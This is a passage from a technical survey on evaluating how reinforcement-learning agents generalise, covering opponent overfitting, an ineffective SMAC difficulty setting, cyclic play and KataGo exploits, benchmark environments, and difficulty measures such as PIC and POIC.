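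Self-play without a pool of opponents can itself lead to overfitting. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an agent can adapt to its current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. One remedy is to draw opponents from the whole pool but pick the more challenging ones more often, so the agent doesn't waste time on those it always beats.

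*PillagerBench* (2025) shows that the effect of practising against an identical copy depends on the game. A language-model agent practised this way in two Minecraft team games. In one, its points difference against built-in opponents improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In the other, where the opponent's strategy matters much more, it worsened from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes.

### A difficulty level that changed nothing

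Ellis and colleagues found that teams could often win battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) without observing anything. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, states that *StarCraft II*'s built-in computer player controls the enemy units. The benchmark nominally sets this player to its "very difficult" level.

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, were building a lighter copy of SMAC and needed to reproduce its opponent. The enemy units' behaviour looked too simple for a strong player, so the team checked it in three battles. One pits six units against 24 in a narrow corridor, one pits two against 64, and one has a mixed army with a healer on each side. The check had three steps:

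1. They fixed the random seed and let the agents pick random actions from those available, so that the runs would be identical unless the opponent changed.
2. They switched the built-in player between its difficulty levels. The enemy units behaved exactly the same each time, and the agents' rewards were equal to at least the tenth decimal place.
3. They removed the built-in player from the game, so that no player controlled the enemy units. The units' behaviour and the rewards still did not change.

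Michalski and colleagues concluded that the built-in player almost certainly never gives the enemy units any orders. The units' only order, which comes from a script in each map file, is to march to a certain point, usually where the agents' units start, and attack anything they meet on the way. SMAClite therefore has no computer player and gives its enemy units only this order.

The check used only randomly acting agents in three of SMAC's 14 battles, so it doesn't strictly rule out that the built-in player would respond to a more skilful team or in another battle. But it is strong evidence that the level is not a usable measure of strength in SMAC.

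If a researcher had tested a trained team at every level, its win rate would have stayed flat, and the team would have seemed to cope with strong opponents as well as with weak ones. Researchers must therefore test a setting before relying on it. A sensible start is to repeat the second step of the SMAClite check, which takes almost no effort. If the runs differ, the setting has some effect, but the researcher still has to find out whether it makes the opponent stronger, for example by having opponents at different levels play one another.

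Later versions of the benchmark offer more varied opponents. According to *MARPO* (2025), SMAC-Hard mixes several scripted strategies, switches between them at random and allows self-play. *SLICR* (2026) adds trained teams with frozen policies and the built-in player at levels 8, 9 and 10, and divides the opponents into seen and unseen. The levels may work in SMAC-Hard because its maps differ from SMAC's, but the same quick check would be worthwhile.

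### Why strength is not a single line

Even a competence setting that works may not put opponents in a meaningful order. A single scale of strength implies that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weaker one. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which this is not true. The table gives the payoff to the player named on the left.

| | v. rock | v. paper | v. scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
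| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A rock-paper-scissors environment could have three levels of opponent, which always play rock at level 1, paper at level 2 and scissors at level 3. An agent that always plays rock would score 0, −1 and 1, so it would seem to fail at the middle level and master the hardest. No order of the levels makes scores fall as the level rises for all three agents that always play the same move.

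The average score also depends on the mix of opponents. Against equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, every agent averages 0. If half the opponents play paper and a quarter play each of the others, an agent that always plays scissors averages 0.25, while one that always plays rock averages −0.25. The choice of opponents therefore determines which agent looks better, and the same problem arises when rating agents across tasks.

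Most games reward skill as well as the right choice of style. In a simple model, player i has strength sᵢ, and its expected winning margin against player j is

f(i, j) = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + k × p(i, j)

Here p(i, j) is the payoff in the rock-paper-scissors table for the two players' styles, and k is the importance of style. The stronger player wins whatever the styles if the players' strengths differ by more than k, but if the difference is smaller, the weaker player wins when its style counters the other's. Widely spaced difficulty levels can therefore be reliably ordered even when neighbouring ones are not.

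Kurach and colleagues found a failure of this kind in football. They trained agent A against the built-in medium opponent, and A beat it by an average of 4.25 goals. They then trained agent B against a frozen copy of A, which B beat by 11.93 goals. However, B lost to the built-in opponent by an average of 0.27 goals, when it should have won easily if strength were a single scale.

### Cycles in real games

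Play is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, breaks this rule. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that cycles are rare among the worst strategies, common among middling ones and rare again among the best. If height represents strength and width the amount of cyclic play, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

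They tested this by building about 1,000 agents per game. To vary strength, they changed the search depth or the number of simulations. To vary play at a given strength, they changed the random seed, and they also included agents that tried to lose. They recorded the results of all the pairings and sorted the agents into clusters:

1. Find an equilibrium, which is a mixture of agents that no single agent can beat on average.
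2. Put the agents in that mixture into the first cluster and remove them.
3. Repeat with the remaining agents until none are left.

A large cluster contains many agents that counter one another, while a series of small clusters is close to a simple ranking. In games that people play, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the clusters were largest among agents of medium strength and much smaller among the weakest and strongest agents. Some games designed for studying theory did not follow this pattern, such as Blotto, where the clusters kept growing with strength.

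*JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) between human players and likewise found that cyclic play was strongest among those with middling ratings. Search budgets and similar settings are therefore probably least reliable for comparing agents of moderate strength.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the proof, the players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a fixed table. People would hardly ever play like this, so the proof shows how complicated a game can be in principle, but not how often an ordinary test will run into a cycle.

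### Weak players that beat strong ones

If cycles fade as skill increases, results among the strongest players should be mostly transitive. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception in Go. The program they trained to exploit KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. The program does not play Go well and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into serious mistakes that a person would avoid. KataGo easily beats the same amateurs, so the results form a cycle.

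More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but it still lost most games. The program exploiting it won 97% of games when KataGo was allowed 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% when it was allowed 10 million. A researcher who varied KataGo's strength only through this budget would have expected it to be nearly unbeatable well below 10 million steps.

This result contradicts the spinning top less than it seems to. Most of the agents that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled were trying to play well against any opponent, so the sample was unlikely to include one that specialised in beating a particular program. Testing against increasingly strong opponents would miss KataGo's weakness for the same reason. Researchers found it by training a program specifically against KataGo, with up to about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

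Training against known exploiters gives an agent only limited protection against new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest exploiter, which then trained to beat the new version of KataGo. The final KataGo could beat the exploiters from all the earlier rounds. But a new exploiter, trained separately with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of its games against it when KataGo had a superhuman search budget. The two other defences the researchers tried also failed against new exploiters.

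### Testing against held-out opponents

Researchers can look for overfitting to opponents in the same way as for overfitting to levels, by keeping some of them out of training. Melting Pot, a suite of games for two to 16 players, has about 85 tests built on this idea. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, divide each test into a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the map, its objects and the rules. The background population consists of the other players, whose policies stay fixed. A test runs as follows:

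1. The researcher trains a group of agents together on the substrate, without access to the background population.
2. The researcher freezes these agents and places one or more of them among players from the background population.
3. The score is the average return of the agents under test. The background players' returns do not count.

In some tests, the agents are in the majority and meet a few strangers. In others, they join an established group and have to work out its conventions. Leibo and colleagues created the background players by rewarding them for particular kinds of behaviour, and sometimes used simple code to combine several behaviours. In *Clean Up*, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One type of background player in this game cleans only when others are cleaning.

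Agents often did well with their training partners and badly with strangers. In *Stag Hunt*, players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating is risky if the others don't. For two of the three learning algorithms, Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained for the group's total reward with agents trained for their own. Both scored similarly in training, but the agents trained for group reward were closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so less cooperative strangers could exploit them.

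A low score can also mean that the background players are hard to play against. Leibo and colleagues therefore trained an "exploiter" directly on each test, and used its score as a rough upper limit and a random player's score as a rough lower limit. The upper limit was sometimes too low. In *King of the Hill*, where teams fight over the centre of the map, the background players were so strong that the exploiter struggled to learn. Agents trained by self-play did better because their opponents had started weak and improved along with them.

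Open competitions supply opponents that no single research group has designed. *AI-Olympics* (Wang, Song et al., 2024) describes eight contests in simulated sports, each with 58 to 166 participants. Participants could watch replays of other entries and prepare counter-strategies, so their opponents were not always new to them. The organisers also could not control how strong the entries were.

A new opponent may expose a weakness only in certain positions. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) examined TiZero, an agent for Google Research Football, by varying where the players and the ball started. In one position, a slow-running attacker got past three TiZero defenders and scored. An average score over full matches could easily hide such a failure.

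Held-out opponents add new styles of play, which a strength setting may not provide. For example, all the built-in opponents in Google Research Football follow the same rules at different speeds. But held-out opponents usually have no common scale of strength, so an agent's loss may be due to the opponent's unfamiliar style or to its strength.

A researcher can separate the effect of an opponent's strength from that of its style by varying both. For example, an agent could train against aggressive and defensive opponents at several search budgets and then face a balanced opponent. The researcher would set the balanced opponent's budget so that a group of reference agents beat it about as often as they beat one of the training opponents. If the agent wins 70% of its games against that training opponent but only 40% against the balanced one, the unfamiliar style is the more likely cause of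 the drop. The reference agents should play in different styles, because a style they all shared might happen to counter the balanced opponent and make it look weaker than it is.

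## Which environments offer which controls

Kirk and colleagues list 55 environments that can test zero-shot generalisation, and 21 of them use seed-based generation. In 11 of those 21, the seed is the researcher's only control, while the other 10 combine it with settings the researcher chooses directly. About half of the 55 are either grid worlds (14) or continuous control tasks such as simulated robots (13). Only one, the robotics environment CausalWorld, makes it easy to vary all four of starting state, dynamics, appearance and reward.

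Environments released since then mainly offer more control or run faster. C-Procgen lets researchers access Procgen's internal settings. XLand-MiniGrid, Craftax and Kinetix run entirely on the graphics card or similar chip that trains the agent. Conventional simulators run on the computer's main processor and have to pass data to and from that chip. These three avoid the transfer and can run thousands of copies of the environment at once.

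Speed matters because an experiment may need a separate training run for each training-set size or difficulty range, and several repeats of each. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report that an agent can train for a billion steps in Craftax in an hour on one graphics card. A single copy of Obstacle Tower, a 3D game from 2019, runs at about 100 steps per second on an older machine, so the same number of steps would take about 115 days. Researchers can shorten this by running many copies in parallel.

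The table compares 15 environments. Speeds are in steps per second and were measured on different machines, so only large differences are meaningful. The speeds for Procgen, XLand-MiniGrid, Craftax and Kinetix include the time spent training the agent.

| Environment | How levels are chosen | Difficulty | Richness | Other players | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Seed | Easy or hard mode | Number of seeds | None | Conventional, about 2,300 |
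| C-Procgen | Direct settings and seed | Map size, agent speed and others | Variety of obstacles and others | None | About 10% slower than Procgen |
| MiniGrid | Seed within a named task | Choice of task | Number of seeds | None | Conventional |
| MiniHack | Level description and seed | Map size, monsters, traps | Objects, terrain, layout | Monsters, chosen by type | About 10% faster than Procgen |
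| Obstacle Tower | Direct settings and seed | Rises with the floor | Five visual themes | None | Conventional, 70 to 100 |
| Animal-AI | Direct settings | Ordered options | Starting state, appearance | None | Conventional |
| CARL | Direct settings | 145 settings, mostly physical | Varies by task | None | Varies by task |
| Kinetix | Size class and seed, or level editor | Number of shapes and joints | Almost any 2D machine | None | Accelerated, 20,000 to 40,000 |
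| XLand | Direct settings and seed | Rules and goals | Layout, physics, appearance, goals | Other agents | Conventional |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Direct settings, or ready-made lists of tasks | Grid size, rooms, chains of rules | Objects, rules, goals | None | Accelerated, about 1 million |
| Craftax | Seed, or edited worlds | No single setting | Number of seeds | None | Accelerated, about 280,000 |
| Distracting Control Suite | Direct settings | Strength of each distraction | Up to 60 background videos | None | Conventional |
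| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge | 14 fixed battles | Choice of battle | None within a battle | Enemy units whose strength level had no effect when checked | Conventional |
| Google Research Football | Direct settings | Strength of opponent | Starting positions | Built-in opponent, from 0 to 1 | Conventional |
| Melting Pot | Fixed set of games | No common scale | Choice of game | Held-out groups of players | Conventional |

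Procgen is suited to measuring how many training levels an agent needs to generalise. C-Procgen can then help identify which property of a new level the agent struggles with. The Distracting Control Suite isolates changes in appearance. The football environment and Melting Pot test how agents cope with stronger or unfamiliar players.

Of the 15, only XLand is closed to outside researchers, but public code can stop working if nobody maintains it. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) noted that the original version of PyVGDL, a tool for building 2D games, was no longer supported. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reported the same of a grid world called KrazyWorld. A paper describes software as it was at release, so a researcher starting a project in 2026 should check when the code last changed and whether it runs with current libraries. Recent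 use is a good sign that code still works. Procgen, for example, still appears in studies from 2026.

### Random detail under fixed settings

Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine random generation with direct control. The researcher sets the main properties, and a generator fills in the fine detail, producing too many levels for an agent to memorise. A performance curve requires both, because direct settings make it easier to confirm that a test level contains a combination of properties the agent has never met, and random generation makes it easier to produce enough different layouts.

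MiniHack builds levels from the parts of NetHack, a hard dungeon game with more than 580 types of monster. The researcher writes a short level description, or a few lines of Python, and can leave any part for the generator to fill in. One example puts two rivers and two monsters in a 10 × 10 area and replaces 5% of the floor with trees. The generator sets the rivers' paths, whether they contain water, lava or ice, and which monsters appear. To plot performance against tree density, a researcher could raise the 5% to 10% and then 20% without changing the rest of the description.

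MiniGrid, an older and simpler collection of grid worlds, offers a list of named tasks, and a seed determines the layout within each. Researchers usually train agents on all seeds except a few held out for testing. Kirk and colleagues point out that this method can rule out memorisation but shows little else about generalisation.

Samvelyan and colleagues rebuilt several MiniGrid tasks in MiniHack so that they could add different kinds of difficulty separately. In MultiRoom, the agent must pass through a series of rooms to reach a goal. The researchers made versions with monsters, with locked doors, with lava in place of walls, and with all three. With two rooms, the additions slowed learning, and agents learned nothing when all three were present. With four rooms, agents made progress only on the plain version and the one with monsters.

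These agents were trained and tested on the same distribution of levels, so the results show how hard each version is to learn, not how well agents generalise. The same is true of KeyRoom, where every method solved the small version and none solved the large one. Samvelyan and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise at scale, but they did not train agents on small rooms and test them on large ones.

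In the same paper's transfer test, PAIRED, the curriculum method in which a teacher builds levels, trained an agent only in a 5 × 5 room where the teacher could place walls, lava, a monster and a locked door. During training, the agent got better at the two-room task with all three additions, although it never trained on that task. So some of what it learned about the separate obstacles carried over to a larger layout.

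MiniHack levels are visually simple, which saves computing time when a research question doesn't involve vision. Obstacle Tower, Kirk and colleagues' other example, is more suitable when vision matters. The agent climbs a tower of up to 100 floors, finding keys, pushing blocks and avoiding enemies before time runs out. A seed determines the floor plans and room contents, and the researcher can control the visual theme, such as "Ancient" or "Industrial". A team led by Unity Technologies developed the environment and released its source code in August 2019, according to the references in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020).

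Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested agents and people on an early version of *Obstacle Tower* with 25 floors. The agents used Rainbow, a standard learning algorithm, and trained on either one tower or 100. The people had five minutes of practice. The table shows the average number of floors completed.

| Test | Agent trained on 1 tower | Agent trained on 100 towers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
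| One fixed tower | 7.0 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| New towers, familiar themes | 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| New towers, new theme | 0.6 | 0.8 | 9.3 |

Training on 100 towers helped with new layouts but hardly at all with a new theme. The last two tests differ only in the theme, so unfamiliar visuals account for most of the fall from 3.4 floors to 0.8. People also did worse with the new theme, which suggests it may be somewhat harder for anyone, but only 15 people took part in the whole study.

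Raising the floor number in Obstacle Tower increases the difficulty but also introduces new rules. Locked doors first appear on floor 5, where agents trained on 100 towers got stuck. Juliani and colleagues suggest that these agents lacked the long-term memory to keep track of which doors were locked. The locked doors would therefore cause a drop at floor 5 in a plot of performance by floor, even if the layout were no more complicated than on floor 4.

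Kirk and colleagues classify Animal-AI, another 3D environment, as having direct settings but no seed-based generation. The settings change a level's starting state and appearance, but not its physics or reward. Animal-AI is therefore better suited to a planned set of tests than to experiments that need thousands of random layouts.

### Changing the physics or the machine

CARL adds direct settings to 20 existing environments, including pendulums, walking robots, *Super Mario* levels and a task in which the agent designs RNA molecules. Of its 145 settings, 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. Most of the settings are continuous, so a researcher can change gravity or friction in small steps. But some values make a task meaningless. With negative gravity, for example, a robot would float away and never reach its goal.

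CARL also lets the researcher choose whether the agent can observe the settings. *Contextualize Me* tested this choice with a walking robot by varying viscosity between 1 and 2.5 times its default value. Agents that could observe the viscosity learned faster, scored higher and failed less often in tests than agents that could not. Agents given all the settings, including those that never changed, did worse in the tests than agents given only the viscosity. In Pendulum, observing the pendulum's length made no meaningful difference to the average score, so hidden settings do not explain every failure.

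CARL mostly changes the physics of a familiar machine, whereas Kinetix generates new 2D machines. Kinetix levels consist of polygons, circles, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, and the agent controls all the motors and thrusters. The researcher chooses small, medium or large levels. Small levels have up to one joint and five polygons, four of which are the floor, ceiling and walls. Large levels have up to six joints and 12 polygons.

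In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on random levels of each size for 5 billion steps, then tested them on unseen hand-made levels of the same size, 74 in all. Agents solved most of the small levels and fewer of the medium ones, and they improved only slowly on the large ones.

This decline should not be attributed entirely to harder test levels, because random large levels also seem more likely to be impossible, which would have given agents training on them less useful practice. A better comparison would test one trained agent on all three sizes, which Kinetix allows because the agent's network can take in any number of shapes. The researchers did test their agents on other sizes, and those trained on medium or large levels could still solve some small ones.

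In one hand-made level, a car must first back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the goal. An agent trained on random large levels reached it about 5% of the time without having practised this level, and did so reliably after a little extra training. Matthews and colleagues stress that this result was unusual and occurred on only two of the 74 levels.

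### Changing the rules and goals

XLand and XLand-MiniGrid test whether an agent can work out what to do in an unfamiliar task. XLand is a 3D world from Google DeepMind in which the layout, physics, appearance and goals can all vary. Agents train on generated tasks and then attempt new ones designed by people. According to Nikulin and colleagues, this line of work has produced agents that adapt to new problems at least as quickly as humans. But training Ada, one of these agents, took five weeks, and researchers without access to XLand cannot repeat the tests or change their settings.

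XLand-MiniGrid is an open environment that reimplements the idea in a grid world. In one task, the agent has to put a red circle next to a green circle, but there is no red circle at the start. One rule turns a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when the agent puts them side by side. Under another rule, the agent can no longer complete the task on that attempt if the purple square ends up next to a yellow circle. In the main experiments, the agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover them by trial and error.

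The researcher can set the grid size, the number of rooms, the number of misleading rules and the length of the chain of rules that leads to the goal. By default, the step limit for each attempt is three times the number of cells in the grid, so larger grids allow more time. This reduces the risk of mistaking a lack of time for a failure to generalise.

There are also four ready-made sets of tasks, called trivial, small, medium and high, each with at least a million tasks. The names refer to diversity, but the average chain of rules also gets longer from one set to the next. If an agent does worse on high than on medium, either the greater variety or the longer chains could be responsible. To separate the two, a researcher can generate new sets with chains of the same length but more varied objects and goals.

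To test generalisation, Nikulin and colleagues removed some types of goal from training and tested the agent only on those. The agent had 25 attempts at each new task and could remember earlier attempts, but its network was not trained further. It did much worse than on the training tasks in all four task sets, even in the trivial set, where no task requires a chain of rules, so long chains were not the only source of difficulty. Nikulin and colleagues recommend comparing agents by their 20th-percentile score, because easy tasks dominate the average.

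### Large generated worlds

Craftax is better suited to questions about exploration and long-term planning. It is a 2D survival game with nine floors, inspired by Minecraft and NetHack, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights increasingly dangerous enemies. A seed generates the whole world. The game also shuffles the potions' effects in each episode, so an agent can't memorise which colour is useful.

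Craftax has no simple difficulty setting, but a researcher can edit a world directly because the program stores its entire state in one accessible object. Matthews and colleagues used this to test several curricula, including versions of ACCEL, which edits the agents' training worlds. They then tested every agent on the same 20 normally generated worlds.

In one version of ACCEL, each edit swapped two random map tiles. Agents trained this way found diamonds in more than 30% of episodes in the edited worlds, but in 7% of episodes in normal ones. The researchers suspect that the swaps made the worlds easier, for example by moving resources closer to the start. The fixed test therefore revealed that the high success rate in training was misleading.

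Craftax is less useful for comparing how well agents generalise to its later floors, because agents have rarely reached them. In the original experiments, even the best agents made almost no progress beyond the first dungeon floor. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best average score to date was 18% of the maximum. Matthews and colleagues recommend XLand-MiniGrid for testing generalisation across a wide range of tasks, since its tasks are much simpler than Craftax's but more varied.

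## Checking that a difficulty setting measures difficulty

Some difficulty settings don't make levels harder. The strength level in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge had no effect on the enemy units, and some levels in Procgen's easy mode are harder than some in its hard mode. A researcher has to decide what "harder" means before checking a setting.

"Difficulty" can mean at least three things. It can be the designer's label, such as the number of cells along each side of a maze. It can be the effort a given algorithm needs, such as the number of training steps before PPO solves 90% of new mazes. It can also be a property of the task itself, such as the length of the shortest program that solves 90% of them. Larger mazes can be harder in the second sense without being harder in the third. Keeping one hand on the left wall leads to the exit of any maze without loops, so with enough time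 the same short program works at every size, but PPO may need far more training on the larger mazes.

### The length of the simplest adequate solution

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, argues that difficulty depends on the complexity of the solution rather than of the environment. A very complex environment can have a very simple solution. For example, a platform game might have elaborate terrain and artwork, but if nothing blocks the way, an agent can finish every level by running right. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) makes the same distinction, using "complexity" for the problem and "difficulty" for the way from the problem to its solution.

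A formal definition comes from Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. Let R(π, μ) be the expected return of policy π on task μ, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the shortfall that the researcher will tolerate. The acceptable policies are

A(μ) = {π : R(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε}

and the difficulty of the task is the length in bits, L(π), of the shortest acceptable policy when written as a program:

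K(μ) = min L(π), over all π in A(μ)

The definition requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change which skill a task tests. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, the agent sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. The dots vary in size, so the panel with fewer dots is not always the lighter one. A program that checks 100 random points in each panel and picks the panel with fewer dark points is right 86.75% of the time without counting any dots, and 74.6% of the time if it checks only 10 points per panel. With a threshold of 80%, the simplest adequate solution therefore need not involve counting, but a threshold close to 100% would rule this program out.

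Program length does not account for running time, so Hernández-Orallo also considers L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ), where S is the expected number of computing steps. Doubling the number of steps adds as much to this sum as lengthening the program by one bit.

The task also has to include many levels. If the same two panels came up every time, "choose left" would be a perfect solution and would take only one bit. A researcher should therefore apply the definition to all the levels a setting can generate.

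The C-test, an earlier intelligence test made of letter series, shows that a measure of this kind can work. Its designers calculated the difficulty of each series from the length and running time of the programs that generate it, without using anyone's answers. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a difficulty of 14. In preliminary experiments, people's results correlated with these values.

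For most simulated environments, nobody can calculate the shortest solution. *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems* (2020) proposes a more practical measure, based on the size of the smallest policy that reaches a given score and combined over the whole range of scores. A researcher could approximate this by training networks of increasing size until one reaches the score. That network's size is only an upper limit on the size needed, because training may have missed a solution that a smaller network could represent.

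### The effort a given algorithm needs

Learning effort is easier to measure. A researcher trains an algorithm and counts the steps it takes to reach a chosen score, but the count depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, trained PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, on 155 deterministic environments (shortened Atari games, Procgen levels and MiniGrid tasks). Within 5 million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, then added a 25% chance that the environment would repeat the agent's previous action. With this change, PPO solved 96 and DQN 76.

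The two studies may have differed in training details, so the added randomness may not explain the whole change. Still, a researcher who used only one algorithm would have concluded that the randomness hardly affects difficulty if that algorithm was PPO, or that it matters a great deal if it was DQN.

With the added randomness, the two algorithms also differed more in which environments took longest to learn. The rank correlation between their orderings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.77 without the randomness and 0.48 with it.

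### The scores of untrained policies

Training many algorithms is expensive, so some researchers look for signs of difficulty in policies that have had no training at all. The method, random weight guessing, works as follows:

1. Choose a neural network and a distribution from which to draw its weights, usually a normal distribution.
2. Draw N sets of weights, each of which defines a policy.
3. Run every policy for M episodes and record the returns.
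4. Compare how much the returns vary between policies with how much they vary between episodes of the same policy.

If returns depend mostly on the weights, changing the weights has a clear effect, so better policies should be easy for a learning algorithm to distinguish from worse ones. Returns that depend mostly on luck give it little guidance.

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, turned this idea into two numbers. Both use entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is:

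H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible value. Entropy is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the entropy of the returns of all the policies together, minus the average entropy of the returns of a single policy:

PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | θ)]

R is the return, θ is a set of weights, and E is the average over all sets. A high PIC is supposed to indicate an easy task.

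Policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) replaces the return with a variable O, which is 1 if an episode counts as optimal and 0 if not:

POIC = H(O) − E[H(O | θ)], where P(O = 1) = exp((r − r_max) / η)

An episode with the highest possible return, r_max, counts as optimal with probability 1, and this probability falls as the return r gets lower. The temperature η determines how quickly it falls. Furuta and colleagues choose the η that maximises POIC.

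The next table applies both measures to four invented tasks, in each of which the highest possible return is 10.

| Task | Returns of untrained policies | PIC (bits) | POIC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half the policies always score 10, the other half always 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Every policy scores 10 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest | 0 | 0 |
| C | Half the policies score 10 in 90% of episodes, the other half in 10%; otherwise 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
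| D | A quarter of the policies always score 0, a quarter 1, a quarter 2 and a quarter 3 | 2.00 | Below 0.01 |

In task C, returns of 0 and 10 are equally common overall, so H(R) is 1 bit. Any one policy gets one of these returns with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an entropy of 0.47 bits, so PIC is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Task D has the highest PIC, although none of its policies comes near a return of 10, because a difference between two bad returns raises PIC as much as one between a bad return and a perfect one. POIC largely avoids this problem.

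Furuta and colleagues first tried the measures on a toy task that they made harder by requiring one, two and then three correct moves. PIC fell from 0.087 to 0.064 and then 0.050, and POIC fell almost identically. They then ran 56,000 untrained policies on each of 12 standard control tasks, for 1,000 episodes per policy. They used the average normalised score of many trained agents as a reference. POIC correlated with this reference at 0.807, compared with 0.372 for the variance of the returns. With only 12 tasks the estimate is rough, and by a standard calculation the true correlation could be from about 0.43 to 0.94.

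In the same tasks, the average score of the untrained policies correlated at only 0.139 with that of the trained agents. The score from random play is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task is to learn, though it is still useful as a baseline. Furuta and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their own measures is that they depend on the chosen distribution of weights. Both measures describe the region where training starts, which may be quite different from the regions training reaches later.

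### Six robot-arm tasks with a known order

The 12 control tasks have little in common, so their true order of difficulty is hard to determine. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) built six closely related tasks whose order of difficulty they could justify in advance. In each, a robot arm on a flat surface must move its tip to a random target within 50 steps.

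The experiments used three arms: one with a single 1-metre link, one with a single 1.65-metre link, and one with two links totalling 1.65 metres. With a longer link, the same joint-angle error produces a larger error at the tip. A second joint makes the motion harder to control because the two links' movements affect each other. Each arm had a dense-reward version and a sparse-reward version. The dense reward rises steadily as the tip approaches the target and includes a penalty for large actions. The sparse reward is 0 when the tip is within 5 cm of the target and −1 at every other step. Sparse rewards normally make learning harder because the agent gets no signal that it is getting closer.

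Nkhumise and colleagues trained agents five times on each task to confirm the expected order of difficulty, using Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for robot control. Under both kinds of reward, the agents learned fastest with the short link, then with the long link, and slowest with two links. With two links and sparse rewards, the algorithm failed until the researchers added a technique for learning from unsuccessful attempts.

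They then ran 10,000 untrained policies on each task. Higher values should mean easier tasks.

| Reward | Arm | PIC | POIC (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 2.628 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two links, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.197 |
| Sparse | Two links, 1.65 m | 0.046 | 0.946 |

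With dense rewards, PIC reverses the three arms' order of difficulty, rating the two-link arm easiest. POIC correctly rates the two-link arm hardest, but wrongly ranks the long single-link arm ahead of the short one. It also rates the two-link arm easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although the standard algorithm could solve only the dense version unaided. When only the sparse-reward versions are compared, both measures rank the arms correctly.

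These errors are not due to a small sample, since the differences held up when the researchers resampled the returns 1,000 times. Other networks and weight distributions also gave the same results. Nkhumise and colleagues suggest two causes: good policies may occupy too small a part of the space of possible weights for random draws to find, and untrained policies can't be used to measure how hard it is to explore.

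The way PIC is estimated may also contribute. The researchers sorted the returns into 100,000 bins but ran each policy for about 500 episodes. A policy's returns can therefore fill at most about 500 bins, which limits its estimated entropy to about 9 bits (log₂ 500), while the entropy of all the policies together can reach about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). With dense rewards, where returns can take almost any value, this limit can make an erratic policy look more consistent than it is, which raises PIC. With sparse rewards there are only 51 possible returns, from −50 to 0, so the distortion should be small, and PIC gives the right order there. Repeating the estimate with far fewer bins would show how much this matters.

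Nkhumise and colleagues propose repeating the measurement around the current policy at intervals during training. This would cover the regions an algorithm visits, but the result would again depend on the algorithm.

### Measures from theory

Theorists have defined difficulty most precisely for tabular environments, which are small enough for a program to list every state and keep a separate estimate for each action in it. Two measures describe different obstacles:

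- **Diameter** is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, for an agent that takes the best route. A large diameter makes an environment hard to explore.
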